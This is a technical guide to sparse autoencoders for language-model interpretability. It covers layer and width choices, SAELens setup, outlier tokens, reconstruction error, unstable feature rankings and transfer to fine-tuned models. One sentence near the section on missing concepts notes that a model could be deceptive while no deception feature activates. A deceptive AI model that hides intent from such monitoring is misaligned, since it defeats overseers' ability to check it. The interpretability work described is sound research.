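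It isn't clear which site SAEs work best on. Lieberum and colleagues found that splice loss was consistently higher for residual stream SAEs than for attention or MLP ones, although their FVU was roughly the same. They suggest this is because any error in the stream affects everything downstream, while one attention or MLP output is only a small part of the stream. On Qwen3 1.7B, however, He and colleagues found that attention SAEs damaged predictions the most. The two suites differ in model, training text and definition of the attention site, so it isn't safe to assume that either result holds for a third model.

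The choice of layer limits which features an SAE can find. If the model doesn't compute something until layer 20, an SAE for layer 10 can't have an active feature for it. When no particular layer is of interest, the four depths that Gemma Scope 2 covers most fully (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model) are a reasonable start. Reconstruction quality also depends on the layer. In Qwen3 1.7B, residual stream SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers and much less well in the next few, then gradually improved.

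Increasing either an SAE's width or its L0 improves reconstruction when the other is held fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports results for released SAEs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16K features and an L0 of 42 had an FVU of 0.245. An SAE with four times as many features and an L0 of 38 had an FVU of 0.213, while one with 16K features and an L0 of about 82 had an FVU of 0.206. Roughly doubling the number of active features therefore helped slightly more than quadrupling the dictionary size.

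Width also affects how specific the features are. A single feature in a narrow SAE often corresponds to several specialised ones in a wider SAE, an effect called feature splitting. Someone looking for a general "legal text" feature may do better with 16K features than with 1M, where they might find separate ones for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Lieberum and colleagues caution that wide SAEs may use some of their capacity for common combinations of existing features instead of new ones. Wider SAEs also need more memory. An SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model, and takes up 19 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

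Google DeepMind found that a higher L0 had no significant effect on how interpretable Gemma 3 1B's features were in an automated test, so the main drawback is having more features to read. On *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one Gemma 3 model's SAEs, Google recommends 64K or 256K features and a "medium" L0 (30–60) for most purposes. A "small" L0 is 10–20 and a "large" one is 60–150, and a configuration file gives the exact value for each SAE.

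### What "canonical" means in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope offers several SAEs for the same layer and width, which differ in L0. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines the canonical one as the SAE whose average L0 is closest to 100. For example, the five SAEs listed for layer 10 with 16K features have L0s of 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395, so the canonical one is the SAE with an L0 of 77.

Google expects canonical SAEs to be "reasonably useful for most tasks", but it didn't choose them by comparing quality or interpretability. Their L0s also vary, so a difference between the canonical SAEs of two layers may come partly from sparsity. A write-up should therefore give the actual L0 as well as the word "canonical". Google also warns on the same page of small labelling errors and duplicate SAEs in the collection, which is another reason to measure L0 directly.

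### From weights to a list of features

SAELens is an open-source library that loads most of these releases in a common format. It works closely with TransformerLens, which names every intermediate value in a model. Each named location is called a hook point, and a hook is a function that reads or changes the value there while the model runs. The SAE in the example below uses blocks.12.hook_resid_post, the residual stream after layer 12 has added its attention and MLP outputs. Numbering starts at 0, so layer 12 is the model's thirteenth layer.

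The following pseudocode is based on SAELens' *Usage Guide*:

```
sae   = load SAE  "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
                  "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
model = load model "gemma-2-2b", without weight processing

tokens = tokenize("The capital of France is")
cache  = run model on tokens and save its activations

x = cache[hook name stored with the SAE]   # tokens × 2,304
z = sae.encode(x)                          # tokens × 16,384
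print the 10 largest coefficients for the last token,
      with their feature numbers
```

Reading the hook name from the SAE's metadata is safer than typing it. The feature numbers in the output are the ones to look up on Neuronpedia.

TransformerLens is optional. With the more widely used Transformers library, a user can attach a PyTorch hook to layer 12 and pass the layer's output to the same encoder, though the hook points have different names. Gemma 3 needs a different SAELens wrapper, which is still in beta.

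The pseudocode reads x without changing the model's computation. SAELens can also attach the SAE to the model, in which case x̂ replaces x and every later layer works from the reconstruction. The `use_error_term` setting adds r back, so the later layers receive the original x. Without the error term, attaching SAEs at several layers makes each later SAE encode activations that the earlier ones have distorted.

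Published sample code can be out of date or wrong. Older examples unpack three objects from the loading function, but since version 6 of SAELens it returns only the SAE. The old form still works but produces a warning. The example on Google's page for Gemma 3 4B requests layer 12 from a folder that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. It also uses a different release name from the one in SAELens' guide.

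### Mismatches and how to notice them

It is easy to give an autoencoder activations from one layer too early or too late. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs number layers from 0, but the release table in *Qwen-Scope* starts at 1. In the Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, so the output of layer 12 (counting from 0) is at index 13. The features will probably still look sensible if the layer is wrong, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar. To check, one can compute FVU for the chosen layer and the layers on either side. The right layer should have the lowest value.

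TransformerLens changes a model's weights by default when loading it. In GPT-2, it removes the mean from everything that the layers write to the residual stream. This changes the activations but not the predictions, because GPT-2 subtracts that mean anyway before using the stream. Most SAEs were trained on unprocessed activations, so SAELens' guide recommends the loading function whose name ends in "no_processing". Gemma Scope's transcoders, which imitate an MLP, are an exception because they require one of the processing steps. Generated text won't reveal a mismatch, but one can check for it by comparing activations from TransformerLens and the Transformers library on the same sentence.

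Input normalisation is another common problem. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs need normalised inputs, while Gemma Scope's need raw activations. Inputs on the wrong scale usually change a JumpReLU SAE's L0, because the pre-activations grow or shrink while the thresholds stay fixed. With a TopK SAE, L0 can look correct even when the scale is wrong, because the encoder keeps k features for any input. FVU is a better test for TopK SAEs, and for OpenAI's it should compare the normalised activation with its reconstruction.

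Numerical precision matters less. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision and found that running both the SAE and the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, had a negligible effect on L0 and splice loss. Those metrics are averages over many tokens, and bfloat16 keeps only about three significant digits, so rounding can still push an individual pre-activation across its threshold. A claim about one weakly active feature on one token is therefore worth rechecking in 32-bit precision. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, can't represent numbers above 65,504. Delisle and Tan used float16 for most of their models but bfloat16 for Gemma.

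Chat models expect special tokens that mark whose turn it is. If the prompt lacks them, the model treats it as plain text, and features connected with answering a user may never activate. The opposite mistake is to add something twice, for example when the chat template inserts a start-of-text token and the tokenizer adds another. Printing the tokens one by one reveals both. (Using a base model's SAE on its chat version is a separate question, because the weights of the model have changed.)

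### Which tokens to leave out

The first token's activation is often enormous, because many models direct attention to it by default when no other token is relevant. Lieberum and colleagues left out start, end and padding tokens in both training and evaluation. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms but didn't report the cutoff. They found these activations mostly at the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B.

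Including these tokens can make the statistics misleading. Delisle and Tan tested a Qwen-Scope SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3 8B with k = 50. Its FVU over all tokens was 1.02, worse than always predicting the average. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms (about one per text, in texts of up to 128 tokens), it was 0.24. At layer 18, leaving out the outliers raised FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. The SAE there reconstructed the outliers better than ordinary tokens, and the outliers accounted for nearly all the variance, so the FVU over all tokens mostly measured how well it reconstructed the outliers.

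The general rule is to keep special tokens in the model's input but exclude them from everything computed with the SAE, including L0, FVU and lists of top features. Dropping position 0 isn't enough. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along a single direction, where a high share is a sign of these outliers. For Gemma 2 2B with texts of up to 512 tokens, the share was 71% whether or not they dropped position 0, but it fell to 12% when they dropped special tokens. Padding on the left would explain this, because it moves the start token away from position 0.

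GPT-2's tokenizer, by contrast, adds no start token by default, so the outlier is an ordinary word and a filter for special tokens misses it. The filter must also drop the first real token. Qwen-Scope needs a limit on the norm too. A limit of ten times the median norm removed the outliers at all three layers that Delisle and Tan tested, but a limit of twenty times the median missed them at layer 30.

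If a model normally receives a start token, leaving it out makes extreme activations harder to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B with the start token, excluding the first position's activations cut the single direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Without the start token, the same exclusion only cut the share from 98% to 91%, because later, ordinary tokens had extreme activations.

Padding can also distort results when short prompts run in a batch, because the model produces activations at padding positions too. If a prompt's features or average L0 differ noticeably between running alone and running in a batch, the padding mask is probably wrong.

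### Acceptance checks

Before interpreting any features, it is worth running the whole setup on ordinary text and comparing the results with published values. Another check doesn't need published values. With SAELens' error term switched on, the model should make the same predictions as without the SAE, apart from rounding. A larger difference means the hook is faulty. Passing this test doesn't show that the SAE suits the layer, because adding the error term r to the reconstruction x̂ gives x however bad x̂ is.

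Next, the average length (norm) of the captured activations should be close to the expected value. For the SAE in the pseudocode, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an average input norm of 149. An average of 1 would mean that something has normalised the activations, and an average of several thousand would suggest that it includes the first token.

L0 should be close to the release's label, though not identical to it. For 24 Gemma Scope SAEs, Delisle and Tan's measurements on Wikipedia text ranged from 3% below the label to 18% above it. Their results for residual stream SAEs near the middle of five models are useful reference points:

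| Release and model | Layer | Width | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | 8 | 32K | 32 | 0.18 (normalised activations) |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 32K | 32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K | 82 | 0.21 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16K | 61 | 0.12 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3 8B | 18 | 64K | 50 | 0.33 (without outliers) |

These figures are useful for checking a setup but not for ranking the releases, because FVU also depends on how each model's variance is spread across directions.

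Published values only apply to similar text of similar length. Delisle and Tan used up to 100,000 tokens, in texts of at most 128 tokens. A released SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVU of 0.04 on pieces of 128 tokens and 0.09 on pieces of 512, with the first token excluded both times. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises over the first tokens of a text, so a few short prompts will make an SAE look better than it is. Their results also varied with the kind of text, with the lowest splice loss on mathematics problems and the highest on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The fairest comparison uses ordinary English prose, in pieces as long as those used for the published value.

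Checking splice loss against a published value starts with the model's loss without the SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia reports a loss of 2.94 without the SAE and 3.05 with the layer 12 SAE in place, a splice loss of 0.11. If a user's own loss without the SAE is far from 2.94, the text or tokenization differs and the splice loss may not be comparable. Loss recovered is not sensitive enough for this check, since a setup with twice the published splice loss would still recover 98%.

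When splicing, it is best to keep the original x at the excluded positions, because a poor reconstruction of the first token can affect every later token through attention. If L0 and FVU match the published values but splice loss is much too high, these positions are the first thing to check. If L0 and FVU are both far off, the cause is more likely the wrong layer, site or normalisation.

The last check compares a single feature's coefficients with those on Neuronpedia, which shows texts on which each feature is strongly active. Running one of that feature's texts through the setup should give nearly the same coefficients on the same tokens. This takes a minute and can catch mistakes that don't show up in averages, such as using an SAE with the right layer and width but a different L0 from the one on Neuronpedia.

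## What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a correctly connected SAE loses part of every activation. The usual score, fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), can greatly understate this loss, and it does not show which concepts are missing.

### How much released autoencoders miss

Delisle and Tan measured the FVU of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. The table shows some of their results for the residual stream. PC1, the first principal component, is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. The last column gives the FVU for everything outside that direction.

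| Release and model | Layer | Width | L0 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 16K | 76 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K | 82 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16K | 72 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 16K | 35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 16K | 127 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 128K | 58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
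| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 128K | 110 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 16K | 58 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16K | 61 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 16K | 62 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 32K | 31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 32K | 32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 128K | 35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
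| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32K | 29 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Llama Scope's errors are the largest, probably in part because its SAEs use only about 30 features per token. In the two smaller Gemma models, FVU grows with depth. In the four SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, greater width makes up for lower L0. An SAE with 128K features reconstructs activations as well with 58 active features as a 16K SAE does with 127.

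Google DeepMind found that splice loss in Gemma 3, as in Gemma 2, was highest for the residual stream, even though FVU was similar across sites. In the intermediate layers of Qwen3 4B, He and colleagues found that attention SAEs explained more of the variance than MLP SAEs but did more damage to the model's predictions. In Qwen3 1.7B, reducing sparsity by raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally lowered the splice loss.

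### Why a small FVU can go with a large splice loss

Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs for ten models, and a lower FVU did not always come with a lower splice loss. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.047 and a splice loss of 0.089. Their SAE for Qwen2.5 7B had an FVU over a hundred times smaller, at 0.0004, but a higher splice loss, at 0.115.

FVU weights all variance equally, regardless of how the model uses it. Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. The SAE could then miss half of the remaining variance, including most of what distinguishes one sentence from another, and still have an FVU of 0.005. Splice loss depends on how later layers use the activation, so an error in a low-variance direction can raise it substantially if those layers rely on that direction.

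An SAE can also have a large reconstruction error but change the model's predictions little. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), this tends to be true of SAEs trained "end to end", which means that the training penalises changes in the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, errors in the activation. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs this way, penalising both. For such an SAE, a mediocre FVU isn't necessarily a defect.

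Comparing models of different sizes is risky for the same reason. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes SAEs for the middle layers of models of different sizes, at the same sparsity. The variance explained rose with model size because the activations varied more, but splicing in the reconstructions degraded the larger models' predictions more.

### How one direction hides the rest of the error

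One direction often holds nearly all the variance. This happens because the activations at the first token, and sometimes at a few others, are enormous. These "massive activations" all point in nearly the same direction, which becomes the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models.

The effect on FVU follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, and split both the error r and the deviation x − x̄ into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Squared lengths at right angles add up, so if V is the total variance:

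- The squared error along PC1 is w₁V · FVU_PC1.
- The squared error outside PC1 is (1 − w₁)V · FVU_outside.

Adding these and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_outside

An SAE trained on massive activations rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, since mistakes there would cost so much. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total. Dropping that term leaves

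FVU_outside ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

In GPT-2 small, PC1 accounts for 96.85% of the variance (w₁), so the FVU outside PC1 should be about 32 times the reported FVU. The measured FVU was 0.0044 overall and 0.141 outside PC1, a ratio of 31.7. The most extreme model was Qwen2.5 7B, where w₁ is 99.89%. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, so the FVU there was about 890 times the overall figure.

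Released SAEs are usually less affected, because most of their developers left out start tokens or normalised the activations. The median ratio between the two FVUs was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, although it reached 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2 the median was 2.1 even though Delisle and Tan had excluded special tokens, so one direction must dominate among ordinary tokens too.

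Total FVU can be misleading when comparing SAEs. The SAE for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B has a much lower total FVU than the one for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (0.12 against 0.21), but its FVU outside PC1 is slightly higher (0.27 against 0.26).

For *Qwen-Scope*, the median ratio was 98.8 over all tokens and about 1.03 without the outliers. The formula doesn't apply when outliers are included, because the developers removed them from the training data and the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. At layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, the SAE reconstructs these tokens so poorly that the FVU outside PC1 is 178.

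### Why the features that look most important may not recur

Massive activations also distort a common way of choosing features to study. Researchers often rank features by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when they set one feature's coefficient to zero in the reconstruction. One would expect another SAE trained on the same data from a different random start to find the top features again.

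Delisle and Tan compared sparse autoencoders from up to five training runs per model. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other run. In GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and three Pythia models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features were shared, compared with 47–63% of all features. The two Gemma 2 models, where the first principal component is less dominant, showed the opposite pattern, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 shared.

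This happens because a single direction can be rebuilt in many ways. Suppose an activation has a component of 100 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 could supply it with a coefficient of 100. Two features could also supply it if each has a component of 0.2 along PC1 and 0.98 perpendicular to it, with the perpendicular parts pointing in opposite directions. With coefficients of 250 each, they add 50 + 50 along PC1, and their perpendicular parts, 245 and −245, cancel. Any other perpendicular direction works just as well, so each training run can settle on a different pair or a larger group.

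Removing one of the two features leaves an uncancelled sideways error of 245, more than twice the size of the component the features were meant to reconstruct. The feature therefore looks extremely important even if its direction means nothing. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature's contribution. In GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B, this alone caused 88–100% of the average rise in loss. Only about 1% of features belonged to these cancelling groups, but they filled the top of the ranking.

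TopK training allows such groups because it limits the number of active features but not the size of their coefficients, so it penalizes two coefficients of 250 no more than two small ones. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on coefficient size for GPT-2 small, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%. For ReLU SAEs, which already have such a penalty, the share was 95–100% in every model Delisle and Tan tested. BatchTopK SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs, and so did JumpReLU SAEs with a simplified way of setting thresholds.

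It is less clear how badly this affects released SAEs. Delisle and Tan tested recurrence on SAEs they trained themselves, on 5 million tokens each and with only four times as many features as dimensions. They also kept the start tokens that most releases leave out. The Gemma 2 results suggest that Gemma Scope users have little to worry about, but it is worth checking any SAE trained with outliers included.

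### Correcting the ranking without retraining

The check needs only the decoder and a sample of activations:

1. Collect activations from ordinary text (Delisle and Tan used 50,000), subtract their mean and compute PC1 as a vector v₁ of length 1.
2. For each feature, compute its alignment with PC1, (d_j · v₁)² / ‖d_j‖².
3. Leave features with an alignment of 0.01 or more out of the importance ranking, but keep them in the SAE.

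A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has an average alignment of about 0.0004, so the cutoff is well above chance. The cutoff removed 0.7–3.9% of the active features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs. Of the 50 highest-ranked features that remained, 77.5–96% recurred in other runs. Reconstruction doesn't change, since the SAE is the same.

The new top features have much smaller effects on the loss. In GPT-2 small, removing one raised it by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. But the new features are more useful for changing a model's preferences. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features from each ranking. In Pythia-1.4B, edits based on the original ranking never succeeded, while those based on the corrected ranking succeeded 32% of the time. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 small (from 0% to 9%) and Qwen2.5 7B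 (from 0% to 4%), and there was no gain in Pythia-160M. In Gemma 2 2B, the edits succeeded about 65% of the time with either ranking.

Some SAEs contain a feature that points almost exactly along PC1. The cutoff removes these features too, even though they recurred in every run. Anyone studying the massive activations themselves would need to look at these features separately.

When the outliers occur only at the first token, a simpler fix is to leave that position out of the loss used for the ranking. This raised recurrence in GPT-2 small from 5.5% to 70%. It wouldn't be enough for Qwen2.5 7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the first position is removed.

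The correction changes which features a user studies but does not reduce the error. To reduce it, Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs on activations without their PC1 component, then added the component back. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the FVU outside PC1 from 0.33 to 0.22 and cut splice loss by 44%. In the other models they measured, the FVU outside PC1 fell by at most 5%, so most of the error in those models has some other cause.

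### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so it is not just random noise. A linear function of the original activation x predicts about half of the error vector r and over 90% of the variation in its length.

There are at least two reasons to expect a linear part. If an SAE shrinks everything by 10%, then r is 0.1x. If the dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, most of x's component along that direction ends up in r, where a linear function can pick it out. The nonlinear part is harder to explain this way and may come from the encoder, which turns features on and off at thresholds and sometimes activates the wrong ones.

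Engels and colleagues found evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. The nonlinear part appeared to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, and new SAEs trained on it did worse than SAEs trained on the linear part. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, to find better coefficients reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Predicting the error from the output of an SAE at an earlier layer helped more, which suggests that some of it carries over from layer to layer.

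They also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, so switching to a wider SAE may do little for a passage that the current one reconstructs poorly. Since r is easy to compute, it makes sense to check its length on the tokens under study instead of relying on the average. A list of active features is much less informative for a token where the SAE misses 60% of the activation than for one where it misses 10%.

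### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Early tests suggested that SAE errors did more harm than their size implied. Replacing x with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from x. Shrinkage didn't explain the difference. These results raised the concern that SAEs might systematically destroy something the model needs.

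The random errors in that comparison probably had too little effect to be a fair baseline, however. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A completely random error is spread evenly over all directions, so much of it falls in ones the model may barely use. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* instead compares SAE errors with random changes that follow the pattern of variation in real activations. It scales each error to a range of lengths and measures how much the model's predictions change. The results for ordinary SAEs were close to those for the matched random changes. End-to-end SAEs gave quite different results, with predictions hardly changing up to an error length of about 50 and then changing sharply.

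*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the milder reading with another test. It moves one activation step by step towards a target and records the step at which the model's output changes fastest. On average, this was about step 41 for another real activation, almost the same for an SAE's reconstruction of one, and about step 52 for a random target. GPT-2 therefore responds to a reconstruction much as it would to a real activation with a little information missing.

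So ordinary SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as expected from changes of that size in directions the model uses. That harm can still be large, and both papers cover only GPT-2.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

SAEs leave out some concepts entirely. Lieberum and colleagues note that wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss completely, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem. Google DeepMind raised the same question a year later for Gemma Scope 2. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries of 32K and 128K features and concluded that the wider ones contain new features as well as more specific versions of old ones.

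Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because training minimises an average over all tokens. Suppose that splitting an existing feature in two would remove 1% of the error on one token in a hundred, while a new feature for a rare concept would remove half the error on one token in a million. If those tokens start with similar errors, the split reduces the average error 200 times as much. Korznikov and colleagues saw this bias towards frequent features in their artificial data. Making every true direction equally common didn't guarantee that an SAE would recover them. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 out of 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

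Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The concept may be too rare in the autoencoder's training text, or the model may compute it only at a later layer. It may be spread over several features, none of which looks relevant alone. The model might represent it in a way that no single direction captures. Even when the dictionary has a suitable feature, the encoder can leave it inactive because the pre-activation falls just short of the threshold.

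The reconstruction error r matters most when someone wants to rule something out. For example, a model could be deceptive even if no feature related to deception is active while it answers a question, because the deception could be represented in r, which the feature list doesn't cover.

A user with labelled examples can narrow down why a feature is absent by training one linear classifier for the concept on x and another on x̂, then testing both on new examples. If only the classifier trained on x works, the SAE has lost the information. If both work, the information survives in the reconstruction, and the next step is to look for a combination of features. If neither works, the layer may not represent the concept linearly, and a different layer is worth trying before a wider SAE. An absent feature is more informative when the concept is common in the SAE's training text and SAEs of several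 widths all lack it, but even then it is better evidence about the dictionary than about the model.

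## Applying an autoencoder to other models, texts and vectors

Training fits an encoder's weights, biases and thresholds to the activations of one model reading one mixture of text. People also use released SAEs on fine-tuned models, on specialised text, and on vectors that no model produced, such as the difference between two activations. Some of these uses work nearly as well as the original use, while others give meaningless lists of features.

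### Chat and fine-tuned versions of a model

Most released SAEs are trained on base models. Researchers first tested in 2024 whether these SAEs still work once the base model has been fine-tuned into a chat model. On general text, an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B had a splice loss of 0.10 in the chat version, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat version. Its FVU was 0.39 rather than 0.31, and it used 126 features per token rather than 101. These figures exclude activations with extreme norms, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at start tokens and line breaks. Including them raises the base SAE's FVU to 0.68.

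The same transfer failed for Gemma 1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually far apart. In another early test, an SAE trained on Mistral-7B worked well on a version of that model fine-tuned for mathematics, while one trained on Gemma 1 2B worked badly on a version fine-tuned for Python. But the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, so the Python training may not have caused the failure.

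In these tests only the model changed, but in practice the text usually changes too. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) separated the two effects, using SAEs trained on web text and the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Giving the base models chat transcripts instead of web text raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat models, still with chat transcripts, added only another 2–3%. Transfer barely raised FVU for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their pretraining data.

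Even an SAE trained on the right model may have been trained on the wrong kind of text. He et al. evaluated their Qwen3 chat SAEs only on the kind of web pages used to train them, so the published scores don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct activations from conversations.

Compressing a model also changes its weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies Gemma Scope SAEs to models with some weights set to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest 30% of weights raised FVU from 0.27 to 0.37 and cut L0 from 89 to 53. Removing the same share with Wanda, which also considers how large each weight's inputs are, raised FVU only to 0.28. The number of changed weights therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an SAE will still work.

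Moving an SAE to a model of a different size takes an extra step because the two models' activation vectors have different lengths. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix and an offset that convert one model's residual stream into another's, then used them to transfer the SAE's weights. They found that small and large models represent things in very similar ways.

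### Good reconstruction with different features

Even when a base SAE reconstructs a chat model's activations well, it may use different features from the ones it uses for the base model. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. They then computed two ratios:

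- The explained ratio is ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖². Below 1, the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.
- The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAEs captured much of what was new in the chat activations. The intersection ratio was only 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this pattern feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones. For each version of Gemma 2 2B, they also listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists, but the two versions received differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

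The intersection ratio could also be low because the encoder is unstable and activates different features after any sizeable change to its input. A useful baseline would be the ratio for two activations of the base model that are as far apart as the pair being compared.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used fixed SAEs to study the changes from fine-tuning directly. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and used the original model's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to compare them with the original on the same text. The table shows the average cosine similarity at the end of fine-tuning, using SAEs with 262K features.

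| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Activations, layer 22 | Coefficients, layer 7 | Coefficients, layer 13 | Coefficients, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

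Chopra concludes that the activations look stable but hide substantial changes in meaning. Part of the gap may come from how cosine similarity works. Suppose every activation contains the same component of length 10, plus a part of length 2 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning turns the second part by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity is still 100/104, or 0.96, even though everything specific to that token has changed. An SAE's biases can absorb the constant component, so its coefficients would reveal the change. But thresholds can also exaggerate small changes by switching features on or off. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop in similarity is due to the thresholds.

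Chopra also examined which features switched on or off most often along the main directions of change. At layer 22, code-related features were the largest group after training on mathematics (only five of 20 features) and on logical inference (only four of ten), although neither task involves programming. The results also depend on which SAE is used. For the tool-calling model, the share of features with no apparent connection to the training goals fell from 42.5% with a 16K SAE to 12% with a 262K one.

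Chopra used Neuronpedia's feature descriptions, which are based on the original model. If fine-tuning changes when a feature activates, its description may no longer fit.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned ones. The SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error with fewer active features, but those for base models were far better at detecting AI-written text. Both the language models and the SAEs differed, so the result doesn't show which caused the gap in detection.

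Google DeepMind reports that the Gemma 3 chat SAEs trained faster, and their sparsity was easier to control, when training started from the base SAEs instead of from scratch. In the early Mistral-7B test, training the base SAE on only 5 million more tokens lowered its FVU on the chat model from 0.68 to 0.35, with extreme activations included. An SAE trained on the chat model for 800 million tokens reached 0.31.

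Starting from the base SAE also makes the two SAEs easier to compare, because each feature in the new one starts as the base feature with the same number. The extra training may have changed the feature, so before treating both versions as the same, a user should check that they have similar decoder directions and respond to the same kinds of text.

### Features that work on one dataset and fail on another

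A feature can also fail to generalise when the model stays the same. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 131K features at layers 20 and 31. To choose features, they used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tested the best features on four other kinds of question:

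- IDK, a dataset in the same style as SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Questions about the age of a person, who is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name.
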